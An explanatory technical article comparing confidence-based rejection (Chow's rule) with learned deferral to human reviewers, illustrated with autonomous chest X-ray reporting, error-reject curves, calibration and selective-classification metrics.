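# Confidence-based rejection and learned deferral: when a classifier can ignore who reviews its uncertain cases

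## Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer

A classifier is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "normal" or "abnormal" for a chest X-ray. Where its mistakes could have serious consequences, organisations often let the classifier decide some cases and have a person decide the rest, so they need a rule for choosing which cases go to the person. The older approach, classification with a reject option, goes back to papers by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970. It hands over the cases on which the classifier is least sure. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed an alternative called learning to defer, in which the choice also depends on where the person tends to go wrong. Learning to defer can avoid errors that the older approach cannot, but it needs records of how people decided past cases,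 and for some patterns of human error it does no better than the older approach.

### A program that clears some X-rays and leaves the rest

Oxipit sells ChestLink, a program that reads chest X-rays. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, ChestLink issues a final report by itself only for images that it scores as normal with high confidence, and the hospital's radiologist reports the rest. The radiologist is the reviewer (much of the literature writes "expert"), the human who decides the cases that the classifier does not. ChestLink holds a European CE mark for this use. British law still requires a human to sign every report, despite a shortage of radiologists. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) put the country's shortfall at 30% and the number of X-rays that have waited more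 than 30 days for a report at about 330,000.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial program on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The radiology news site AuntMinnie identifies the program as ChestLink. Three thoracic radiologists classed 429 of the images as normal and 1,100 as abnormal. The program marked 130 as "high confidence normal", and 10 of those were abnormal. Its coverage, the share of cases that a classifier decides itself, was therefore 8.5% (130 of 1,529). Its selective risk, the error rate on those cases, was 7.7% (10 of 130). The paper's headline figure, a sensitivity of 99.1%, looks better because it counts the same ten errors against all 1,100 abnormal images, nearly all of which the program would have left to a radiologist. The selective risk is the relevant figure for a patient whose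 X-ray no radiologist will see, although only one of the ten missed findings was critical.

The "high confidence" label is based on a number. A classifier typically computes a probability for each class, and the simplest measure of its confidence is the highest of these. If it gives 0.97 to "normal" and 0.03 to "abnormal", it answers "normal" with confidence 0.97. This confidence is an estimate of s(x), the true probability that the classifier is right on case x, and it can be wrong.

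The operator sets a threshold on that number, and a laxer threshold increases both coverage and errors. Plesner's group measured this tradeoff on 1,961 patients in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). The counts below are calculated from the paper's sensitivities and specificities, with misses rounded to whole images.

| Sensitivity setting | Images the program clears | Coverage | Wrongly cleared | Selective risk |
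|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 180 | 9% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | about 356 | 18% | 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | about 410 | 21% | 25 | 6% |

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues point out in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), that a classifier makes too many errors if it answers in almost every case, but saves no work if it answers in almost none.

Available staff time often determines which range of classifier scores is sent for human review. A review budget is the largest share of cases that may go to reviewers. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a budget of 1% for a classifier that looks for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. They searched for the range of scores to refer that gave the classifier and human the highest joint accuracy within the budget. At 1%, people would review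 about 1,000 of 109,000 photographs a month, which would take at most about 3 hours instead of the 302 needed to review them all.

### Confidence-only deferral and learned deferral

A budget fixes how many cases go to review, but not which ones. Confidence-only deferral sends a case to review when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, whoever the reviewer is. Learned deferral uses a rule fitted to records of a reviewer's decisions, so the rule depends on where that reviewer makes mistakes. It also involves m(x), the probability that the reviewer is right on case x. The reviewer advantage, m(x) − s(x), is the accuracy gained by sending case x to the reviewer, where s(x) is the probability that the classifier is right.

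If the only goal is to minimize errors, the best policy is to send exactly the cases with a positive reviewer advantage. For a given case, each option has a fixed probability of error, so the best choice is the option with the lowest probability. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves this for any number of reviewers. If the reviewer's time on one case counts as c errors, the advantage has to exceed c.

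A low s(x) does not guarantee a positive advantage, because the reviewer may be bad at the same cases. In the Danish test of 2023, the hospitals' radiologists identified 72.3% of the abnormal images and 93.5% of the critical ones in their reports. The program missed one critical image, an X-ray with very faint signs of pneumonia. The hospital's radiologist had also called it normal, according to the Radiological Society of North America's news item *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023), so sending it to that radiologist for review would have gained nothing.

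Madras and colleagues describe a case in which the two approaches conflict. A classifier screens skin lesions for melanoma and does badly on melanomas without pigment, but the doctor who reviews its uncertain cases does even worse on them. In an invented example, the classifier is right about a pale lesion with probability 0.60 and the doctor with probability 0.50. For a dark lesion, the probabilities are 0.90 for the classifier and 0.97 for the doctor. The doctor has time to review only one of the two lesions.

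Confidence-only deferral sends the doctor the pale lesion, giving an expected 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40 correct answers. Learned deferral, if it estimates the doctor's skill well, sends the dark one instead, giving 0.60 + 0.97 = 1.57. The classifier alone would score 1.50, so having the doctor review the case where the classifier is least confident is worse here than having no review.

Class probabilities measure how ambiguous a label is, but *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) argues that a useful deferral rule has to pick out ambiguity that gives the reviewer an advantage over the classifier. Similarly, Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor's decisions are skewed against some group of patients, a less biased classifier should keep more of that group's cases.

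Accuracy counts all errors equally, but hospitals consider some errors worse than others. When Plesner's group set their program to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, 87.2%, it missed 27 critical findings, while the reports missed 14. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, Plesner attributes this to radiologists' knowledge of the patient's clinical situation. A loss function accounts for differences in severity by giving each error its own weight, and the relation between the two approaches is easiest to see in terms of losses.

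### When the reviewer drops out of the problem

Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives coincide if the reviewer's loss is constant. Write Lᵢ for the classifier's loss on case i and Rᵢ for the reviewer's loss on it, and let rᵢ be 1 if the case goes to review and 0 if it does not. Classification with a reject option charges a fixed price d, the rejection cost, for every case the classifier leaves unanswered. The aim is to minimise

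Σ [(1 − rᵢ) Lᵢ + rᵢ d].

Learning to defer charges whatever the reviewer's answer costs, plus the review cost c:

Σ [(1 − rᵢ) Lᵢ + rᵢ (Rᵢ + c)].

If Rᵢ equals the same number α on every case, then setting c = d − α makes Rᵢ + c equal d, so the sums are identical term by term.

Taken literally the condition is severe. If loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, only a reviewer who is always right, or always wrong, has the same loss on every case. But a deferral rule can use only what is known about a case beforehand, so it is enough for the reviewer's expected loss to be constant, which means that m(x) is the same for every x. (Some uneven patterns of reviewer error leave confidence sufficient as well.)

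In the equation d = α + c, the fixed penalty d for sending a case to review is the reviewer's error rate α plus the reviewer's time per case c, measured in errors. If a reviewer errs on 5% of cases of every kind, and their time on one case counts as 0.03 of an error, then d is 0.08. Under Chow's rule, the classifier should then keep every case on which its own chance of error is below 8%.

Madras and colleagues also tested the equivalence by training networks both ways, with an oracle as the reviewer. They added a penalty for unfairness, which the proof does not cover, and the two sets of networks still traded accuracy against fairness in almost the same way. The researchers did not expect real decision-makers to meet the condition.

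### Reasons to leave the reviewer out

Confidence-only deferral is convenient because it needs no records of reviewer decisions. Standard training for learned deferral requires the true label of every training case and a record of whether each reviewer got that case right, as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) explains. Such records are so scarce that researchers commonly simulate them. For a chest X-ray experiment in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag simulated a radiologist whose probability of being right depended on whether the image showed a medical support device.

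Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) faced this difficulty with real readings in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. Their main dataset has 324 X-rays and readings by up to ten radiologists, but different radiologists had read different images. Fitting a separate rule for each radiologist would have left only a fraction of the data for each rule, so they pooled the readings into one composite radiologist. The best rule for choosing between the program and this composite was right 92.0% of the time, the same as the program alone. Sun and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the rule had learned chance patterns in a small sample. Pooling also hides the differences between readers, so the result is weak evidence about a rule fitted to one radiologist with a long record.

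A rule fitted to one radiologist's errors may be wrong for the next one, while a confidence threshold needs no retraining when staff change, though the best threshold can still move if the new staff are better or worse overall. One person's reliability can also change. Mou and Wynn (2026) note in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most methods treat the reviewer's reliability as fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases shift it. Madras and colleagues were more hopeful. They suggested collecting decisions from many people, because people tend to err in similar ways and a rule fitted to those decisions might also work for new reviewers.

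### Whether to defer, to whom, and what to show

Confidence-only and learned deferral are competing ways to decide whether a classifier should hand off a case. Discussions of deferral often conflate this decision with the choices of who receives the case and what that person sees.

The choice of reviewer matters only if there are several. The optimal rule in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* sends a case to the reviewer most likely to be right about it, but only if the classifier is less likely to be right than that reviewer. In practice, a hospital can decide whether to defer separately from who reviews the case, for instance by deferring on confidence alone and then giving the image to a chest specialist.

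What the reviewer sees can matter more than either. Sun and colleagues then added an option for their rule to send the radiologist the program's output along with the image, and accuracy rose from 92.0% to 97.5%. This gain depended on the radiologist seeing that output, so it should not be credited to better deferral. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) combines the choice of reviewer and the choice of advice in one formal model.

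Telling people that a classifier has deferred is enough to change how accurately they judge a case. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 participants 80 wildlife photographs, all of them deferred by the classifier. With no information about the classifier, participants judged 58.4% correctly. When told only that it had deferred, they judged 61.9% correctly, perhaps because they expected a hard image and concentrated. Showing them the classifier's prediction lowered their accuracy.

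Clinicians responded less well to such notices. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments in written cases of hospital patients whose breathlessness could have up to three causes. Without AI, the clinicians missed 31% of the needed treatments. When a program withheld its prediction for a cause and displayed a message that it was deferring to them, they missed 42%. Their rate of unnecessary treatment hardly changed. They may have taken a missing prediction as a hint that the disease was absent, or given more weight to the causes for which the program did show a prediction. The same kind of notice helped the Serengeti participants, perhaps because they had only one yes-or-no question to answer, with no other predictions alongside it.

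So m(x) depends on working conditions as well as on the person. Records that a hospital collected before it installed a classifier show how its radiologists performed under the old conditions, and a deferral rule fitted to those records can misjudge how they perform under the new ones. Nash and colleagues also warn that, over time, radiologists who no longer see the easy normal images may tire and make more errors on the harder images that remain, and may gradually lose their sense of what a normal chest looks like. The same risk would arise under confidence-only deferral.

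## Chow's rule and the price of not answering

C. K. Chow's 1957 paper was about machines that read numerals in magnetic ink on cheques. A smudged 3 can look like an 8, and a misread digit usually does far more harm than one the machine sets aside. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, gave the machine an extra output, "reject", and used statistical decision theory to work out when the machine should use it. His second paper, written at IBM and published in 1970, showed how errors fall as rejections rise. The IEEE Press collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both.

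### Deriving the rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and not answering costs d. For case x, let pₖ(x) be the true probability of class k. The answer k is wrong with probability 1 − pₖ(x), and this is also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable class, at an expected cost of 1 − max pₖ(x). Not answering costs d whatever the true class is. So the classifier should answer if 1 − max pₖ(x) is at most d, which is the same as

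max pₖ(x) ≥ 1 − d.

Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers or rejects each case, whichever has the lower expected loss. The decision on one case does not affect the loss on any other, so this also minimizes the total expected loss. If the classifier's class probabilities are correct, the highest one is s(x), the probability that its answer is right.

The costs can be in any unit, because only their relative size matters. Chow (1970) calculates d by subtracting the cost of a right answer from the cost of not answering, then dividing by the difference in cost between a wrong answer and a right one. If a wrong answer costs £500, an unanswered case £40 and a right answer nothing, d is 40/500 = 0.08.

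When the penalty d for not answering is above 1 − 1/L, where L is the number of classes, answering is always better, even when all classes look equally likely. The class probabilities add up to 1, so the highest is at least 1/L, and the best answer is wrong with probability at most 1 − 1/L. For two classes the limit is 0.5, since a random guess is wrong half the time on average, as Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri point out in *Learning with Rejection*. For ten digits it is 0.9. With d between 0.5 and 0.9, a digit classifier would sometimes give answers that are more likely wrong than right. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, keep d below 0.5, as most of the literature does, which prevents this.

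Suppose a chest X-ray is either normal or abnormal, p is the probability that it is abnormal, and the loss d from not answering is 0.08. The classifier should answer "normal" if p is at most 0.08, answer "abnormal" if p is at least 0.92, and otherwise leave the image unanswered. At p = 0.05, answering "normal" has an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than 0.08. At p = 0.30, "normal" is still the better of the two answers, but its expected loss is 0.30, so leaving the image unanswered reduces the expected loss by 0.22.

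### The error-reject curve

The operator can change the threshold, and each setting gives an error rate and a reject rate. A hypothetical batch of 1,000 X-rays shows how the two rates change together. The classifier would make 70 errors on average if it answered every case. The X-rays go to review in groups, starting with those the classifier is least certain about.

| Images in group | Classifier's chance of error | Expected errors in group | Total sent, including this group | Classifier errors left |
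|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 150 | 30 |
| 150 | 10% | 15 | 300 | 15 |
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 500 | 5 |
| 500 | 1% | 5 | 1,000 | 0 |

With d = 0.08, Chow's rule leaves the first three groups unanswered. These 300 images add 24 to the loss and the remaining errors add 15, for a total of 39. Leaving only 150 images unanswered would give a total of 42, and leaving 500 unanswered would give 45.

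Let t be the threshold on the chance of error, so that the classifier leaves every case on which this chance exceeds t. Let R be the share of cases it leaves and E the number of errors it makes divided by the number of all cases, including those it leaves. (E is therefore the selective risk multiplied by the coverage.) Now lower the threshold slightly, from t to t − Δt. The cases that this adds to the review pile all have a chance of error between t − Δt and t. If they make up a share ΔR of all cases, E falls by at least (t − Δt)ΔR and at most tΔR. As Δt shrinks to zero the two bounds meet, which gives

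dE/dR = −t.

The slope of the error-reject curve is thus the negative of the chance of error at the threshold. In the table, rejecting an image from the third group of 150 removes 0.10 errors on average, because the classifier is wrong on 10% of them.

For someone buying review time, t is the number of classifier errors that reviewing one more case removes. It starts at no more than 1 − 1/L, where L is the number of classes, and falls as more cases are reviewed, so each further hour of review removes fewer errors than the last. With two classes, the classifier would have been right on at least half of the cases sent for review at any threshold.

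Chow's 1970 paper includes an example with two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, its formulas give an error rate of 15.9% with no rejection. Rejecting the 10% of cases nearest the midpoint lowers the error rate to 11.4%, which avoids about 0.45 errors per rejected case. Raising the reject rate from 33% to 52% lowers the error rate only from 4.5% to 1.8%, which avoids about 0.15 errors per additional rejected case.

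The buyer should use this marginal figure, rather than the average, to decide whether to send more images. In the X-ray batch, sending 300 images removes 55 errors, an average of 0.18 per review, but the next 200 would remove only 0.05 each. If a review has to remove at least 0.08 errors to be worth its cost, those 200 are not worth sending.

Adding up the slopes from R = 1, where the classifier answers nothing and makes no errors, recovers the whole error rate:

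E(R) = ∫ t dR, taken from R to 1.

Chow saw that an engineer could use this formula to calculate the error rate from the reject rates at different thresholds, without knowing the true class of any case. This is useful because a machine can count its own rejections, but people have to inspect its decisions to find the errors. The calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities that are compared with the thresholds.

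### Fixing a cost, an error rate or a workload

Many organisations cannot assign a cost to an unanswered case. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) mentions applications in which errors and rejections have costs in different physical units. In such cases, the operator can set an error target or a workload instead.

| What the operator fixes | What the rule optimises | Threshold on the chance of error |
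|---|---|---|
| Rejection cost d | Lowest total cost | d |
| Highest acceptable selective risk | Highest coverage | The level at which the average over the answered cases reaches the target |
| Lowest acceptable coverage | Lowest selective risk | The level that leaves the required share of cases below it |

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with the optimal rule both for a fixed penalty per rejection and for a fixed rejection rate. It recommends a fixed rate where processing rejected cases is the bottleneck. A fixed penalty does not control the share of cases that a classifier answers. According to *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning* (2015), this makes it hard to compare two classifiers, since one may answer far more cases than the other.

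Franc and colleagues proved that the three problems have optimal strategies of the same form. In each, the classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and gives it if that loss is below a threshold. The problems differ only in how the threshold is found. A hospital that sends exactly 150 of the 1,000 X-rays to review is therefore acting as if d were somewhere between 0.10 and 0.20, whether or not anyone there has thought about how much loss to assign to an unanswered case. If its managers believe the true figure is 0.08, they are sending too few X-rays to review.

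The rejection threshold can be higher than the target error rate. Suppose the hospital wants a selective risk of 3%. The two most certain groups hold 700 images with 15 expected errors, or 2.1%, so the classifier can also answer some riskier images. Answering all 150 images in the 10% group would raise the selective risk to 3.5%, so the best strategy is to answer about 86 of them, chosen at random, and reject the rest. The threshold is then 10%, more than three times the target, because the many safer images keep the average error low. Random selection is necessary only when many cases tie exactly at the threshold. It is never necessary with a fixed rejection cost, because answering and rejecting then have the same expected cost at the threshold.

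### When some errors are worse than others

The 1957 paper allowed a separate cost for each kind of mistake. In Chow's example, reading a 4 as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a 9. The same derivation works with expected cost in place of the chance of error. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general rule for any loss function and any fixed classifier, which is to reject a case when the expected loss of the classifier's answer is at least the rejection cost.

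Suppose that missing an abnormal X-ray has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss of 0.2, while d, the loss for not answering, is still 0.08. If p is the probability that the image is abnormal, the answer "normal" has an expected loss of p, and "abnormal" has an expected loss of 0.2(1 − p). Both exceed 0.08 when p is between 0.08 and 0.60, so the classifier should leave those images unanswered. When both errors had a loss of 1, the range was 0.08 to 0.92.

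A single threshold on the highest class probability no longer works. The classifier has a confidence of 0.70 both for an image with p = 0.70 and for one with p = 0.30. It should answer "abnormal" for the first, where the expected loss is 0.06, but decline to answer for the second, where even the best answer has an expected loss of 0.14. Confidence-only deferral can handle this if the operator ranks cases by expected loss or sets a separate threshold for each answer.

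The drawback is that someone has to supply all these costs. The version with a fixed workload needs the costs of the errors but not the cost of a rejection, as *MOBA* (2019) explains.

### Where the reviewer is hidden

Chow's rule has no term for a person who reviews rejected cases. In the 1970 paper, rejected patterns go to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection", and each rejection carries the same penalty whatever happens there. Cortes and colleagues give other interpretations of the penalty, such as the cost of further medical tests or of passing a caller to a customer representative.

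If the unanswered cases go to a reviewer who is right with the same probability m on every case, the earlier equation d = α + c becomes

d = (1 − m) + c.

The classifier should then answer when s(x) ≥ m − c.

The rule uses only one number about the reviewer, d. A radiologist who is right 95% of the time at a review cost of 0.03 and a slower colleague who is right 98% of the time at a cost of 0.06 both give d = 0.08, so they would receive the same X-rays. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time at a cost of 0.03 gives d = 0.23 and would receive only the 50 least certain images in the batch.

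A manager who sets d from staff time alone will send too many cases for review. With the first radiologist, d would be 0.03 instead of 0.08, and the manager would send 500 images instead of 300. The classifier and the radiologist are each wrong on 5% of the extra 200 images, so reviewing them uses staff time equivalent to 6 errors without reducing the number of errors.

The formula also shows when a reviewer is too unreliable to use. In the Serengeti experiment, participants who knew nothing about the classifier correctly judged 58.4% of the photographs it deferred. That makes d at least 0.416, even if their time is free. Sending them photographs reduces errors only where the classifier's chance of error is above 41.6%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

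Even m drops out if the number of reviews is fixed in advance and the reviewers must use all of them. Suppose that exactly K cases go to review. The expected number of errors is

(sum of 1 − s(x) over the cases the classifier keeps) + K(1 − m).

The second term is the same whichever K cases the operator sends, so the way to minimise the total is to send the K cases with the lowest s(x), however accurate the reviewer is. With 150 reviews, the best choice in the X-ray batch is the first two groups. A reviewer with m = 0.95 reduces the expected errors from 70 to 37.5, while one with m = 0.70 raises them to 75. The second reviewer removes 5 errors on the first 50 images and adds 10 on the next 100, but no other choice of 150 would do better. If the budget is only a maximum, m matters again, because the operator should stop sending cases once s(x) reaches m − c.

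Under a fixed workload the classifier's probabilities do not even have to be right, as long as they put the cases in the right order. Franc and colleagues call any score that preserves the order of expected losses a "proper uncertainty score", and show that such a score is enough to build the optimal strategy. (How well real confidence scores do this is a separate question.)

All of this depends on m being constant. Cortes and colleagues start from a more general loss in which the rejection cost c(x) may vary by case, then take it as constant for simplicity. If c(x) is the reviewer's chance of error on case x plus the review cost, their general loss is the objective of learned deferral. The 1957 paper also allowed some variation, because it let the cost of a rejection depend on the true class. An engineer could use that to describe a reviewer who misreads abnormal images more often than normal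 ones, but not one whose errors depend on other features of the image.

### When the probabilities are estimates

Chow's rule is optimal when the true class probabilities are known. In practice, a classifier estimates them from training data, and the plug-in approach uses these estimates in the rule as if they were true. If the classifier gives "normal" a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.85, then at d = 0.08 it answers with an expected loss of 0.15, although rejecting the case would have a loss of only 0.08.

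*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) derives a two-part upper bound on the extra cost of using estimated probabilities. The first part grows with the error in those estimates on the cases the classifier answers. The second is the probability of choosing wrongly between answering and rejecting, multiplied by the gap between the rejection cost and the lowest achievable chance of error on the case. Wrong choices are most likely close to the threshold, where estimates easily fall on the wrong side, but they also add the least cost there. For example, wrongly answering on an image with a true chance of error of 9% adds only 0.01. Larger extra costs come from estimates that are far off.

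If a classifier's confidences are all too high but rank the cases correctly, an operator who fixes the number of cases sent for review still sends the right ones, but an operator who fixes the rejection cost sends too few. The overconfidence also makes Chow's method of calculating errors without labels give too low a figure, so the method doesn't reveal the problem.

If the probability estimates are worse for some classes than for others, the ranking of cases by confidence becomes less reliable too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, a classifier that overestimates the probability of "normal" could have a higher threshold for giving that answer.

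Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating the probabilities. At d = 0.2, a classifier only has to detect whether a class has a probability above 0.8, so it doesn't need to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96. They show that two ordinary yes-or-no classifiers are enough when there are two classes. At d = 0.08, one would learn to predict "abnormal" whenever p exceeds 0.08, and the other only when p exceeds 0.92. If the two agree, the system gives their answer, and if they disagree, it rejects the case. Because d is part of the training objective, the classifiers must be retrained whenever review costs change.

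Scarce training data cause a different problem. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from the cases themselves, such as an image that fits two diagnoses equally well, from uncertainty that more training data would remove. The plug-in approach uses the single best-fitting model, so it represents only the first kind. Suppose two models fit a small training set about equally well, but one gives an unusual image a 0.99 probability of being normal and the other gives it 0.71. A plug-in rule that happens to use the first model answers with 0.99 confidence. A Bayesian rule averages over the models, which gives 0.85 if they are equally plausible, and rejects the image at d = 0.08.

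Franc and Paplham also propose a rule that rejects only on the second kind of uncertainty. It compares the classifier with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities, and rejects a case if the expected difference in loss, called the regret, exceeds a set penalty for not answering. The regret rule accepts an image that would be ambiguous even to the ideal classifier, whereas the Bayesian version of Chow's rule would send it to review. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) likewise separates the total loss on accepted cases from the part due to the model's own imperfections.

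Which of the two is better depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer is right equally often on every image, ambiguous images are worth sending for review, and the Bayesian version is better. If the reviewer sees no more in the image than the ideal classifier would, and so is wrong as often as that classifier on ambiguous images, the regret equals the reviewer advantage, and the price should be set to the review cost c.

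## How well a confidence score ranks errors

When staff time fixes the number of reviews, a confidence score only has to rank cases correctly by how likely the classifier is to be wrong. In practice, the ranking is partly correct. It is less accurate on unfamiliar data and for some groups of people.

### Computing a score

A neural network classifier outputs one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. The most common confidence score is the highest of these probabilities. Another is the margin, which is the highest probability minus the second highest. A third is entropy, the sum of −pₖ ln pₖ over the classes, where pₖ is the probability of class k. High entropy means low confidence.

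With two classes, these three scores always give the same order. With more classes they can disagree:

| Image | Class probabilities | Highest | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Second | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

The first image is less certain by margin, and the second is less certain by entropy. The highest probability is one half for both, so if the probabilities are correct, the classifier is right half the time on each. A score used for counting errors should therefore rank the two images equally, as the highest probability does.

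An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points. Its confidence can be the share of networks that give the most common answer, or the highest probability after averaging the networks' probabilities. Networks tend to disagree where the training data doesn't determine the answer, and a single network's probabilities may not reveal this uncertainty. An ensemble takes several times as much computing as a single network.

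Conformal prediction gives a set of classes instead of one answer. Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled images that the classifier did not train on. For each, staff subtract the probability of the true class from 1, and they take the 90th smallest result, say 0.70. The set for a new image then contains every class with a probability of at least 0.30. If new images come from the same population as the 99, the set includes the true class at least 90% of the time on average. The size of the set can serve as a confidence score, since a larger set means more uncertainty. It is a coarse score, because many cases have sets of the same size. (Conformal sets can also help to choose a reviewer.)

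All these scores are computed from the network's output. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the classifier cannot separate the classes, from novelty rejection, where a case is unlike the training data. Class probabilities work better for ambiguity than for novelty, because a network can give one class a high probability even when the image is unlike any it has trained on. Some researchers therefore measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of its training images.

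### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Each of the five X-rays in the table below represents many similar ones.

| X-ray | True chance that the classifier is right, s(x) | Overconfident score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
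| E | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

If the classifier answers all five, it makes 0.90 errors on average. Suppose the reviewer has time for two. Ranking by the overconfident score sends D and E to review, just as ranking by the true probabilities would, and leaves 0.16 expected errors. The constant score of 0.82 is perfectly calibrated, because the classifier is right on 82% of the cases. But it ranks all the X-rays equally, so the two for review have to be chosen at random, which leaves 0.54 errors on average. A strictly increasing transformation of a score keeps the cases in the same order, so it doesn't change which ones go to review under a fixed budget.

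Calibration matters when the threshold is derived from a cost. With a rejection cost of 0.08, C, D and E should go to review because their s(x) is below 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. The expected loss is then 0.06 for errors plus 0.24 for reviews, or 0.30. The overconfident scores are all above 0.92, so an operator who trusted them would send nothing to review and have an expected loss of 0.90. Calibration also matters if a rule compares the classifier's confidence with an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy.

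An operator can repair calibration by fitting an increasing curve from the score to the share of right answers on labelled cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains that this leaves the ranking unchanged. Histogram binning, which replaces every score in a range with one value, can damage the ranking by creating ties. Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number, and with three or more classes it can change the order slightly. For example, dividing by 2 gives the tied images in the first table different highest probabilities, 0.47 and 0.41. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling made networks better calibrated but left the ranking of their errors almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks improved both calibration and ranking.

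### The risk-coverage curve

To test a ranking, researchers sort labelled cases by confidence and let the classifier answer more and more of them, starting with the most confident. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at each level of coverage. A hospital that knows its review budget can read the risk it will face from the curve.

Researchers usually compare methods by a single number, most commonly the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. A classifier that makes few errors has a low AURC even if it ranks them badly. Excess AURC therefore subtracts the area for a perfect order, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. Relative AURC, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses, rescales the excess so that 0 means a perfect order and 1 a random one. Another measure, the AUROC, is the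 probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect order and 0.5 for a random one.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticise all four measures. AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. An error ranked first by confidence raises the selective risk at every level of coverage, especially at low coverage, where there are few other answers to dilute it. Among 10,000 test cases, it adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking. Excess and relative AURC have the same fault, and excess AURC still depends partly on the classifier's accuracy. AUROC does not measure accuracy, so a classifier that is often wrong can score better than one that is rarely wrong.

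Their replacement, AUGRC, averages the share of all cases that are answered wrongly. This share is the quantity E in Chow's error-reject curve, so AUGRC is the area under that curve. An error on the most confident case counts only twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking. The table shows the measures for ten cases with two errors.

| Places of the two errors, from most confident | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
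|---|---|---|---|
| 9th and 10th | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| 5th and 6th | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 1st and 10th | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |

The last two orders have the same AUROC and AUGRC, but moving one error to first place doubles the AURC. Traub and colleagues found the same effect in real data. On CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs in ten classes, AURC was better for a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because the other method had made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. They also compared 13 scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

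The area under a curve also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A hospital that can review only 10% of its images gains nothing from a score that does well only when the hospital reviews 60%. None of these measures includes the reviewer's errors, so a better area does not guarantee fewer errors from the classifier and reviewer together.

### How close classifiers come to a perfect order

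On ordinary test images, reviewing a modest share chosen by a simple confidence score catches most errors. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 that was wrong on 708 of 10,000 test images. With one threshold on entropy, the network answered 84.8% of the images and was wrong on 2.05% of those. The other 15.2%, about 1,520 images, contained about 534 errors, or three quarters of the total. A random 15.2% would have contained about 108, and a perfect ranking would have caught all 708 errors in 708 reviews.

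Entropy and the highest predicted probability ranked errors equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.923. Distance from the average representation of the predicted class reached only 0.822, and adding it to the other two scores lowered their combined AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. These results come from a single network and a deliberately basic distance measure.

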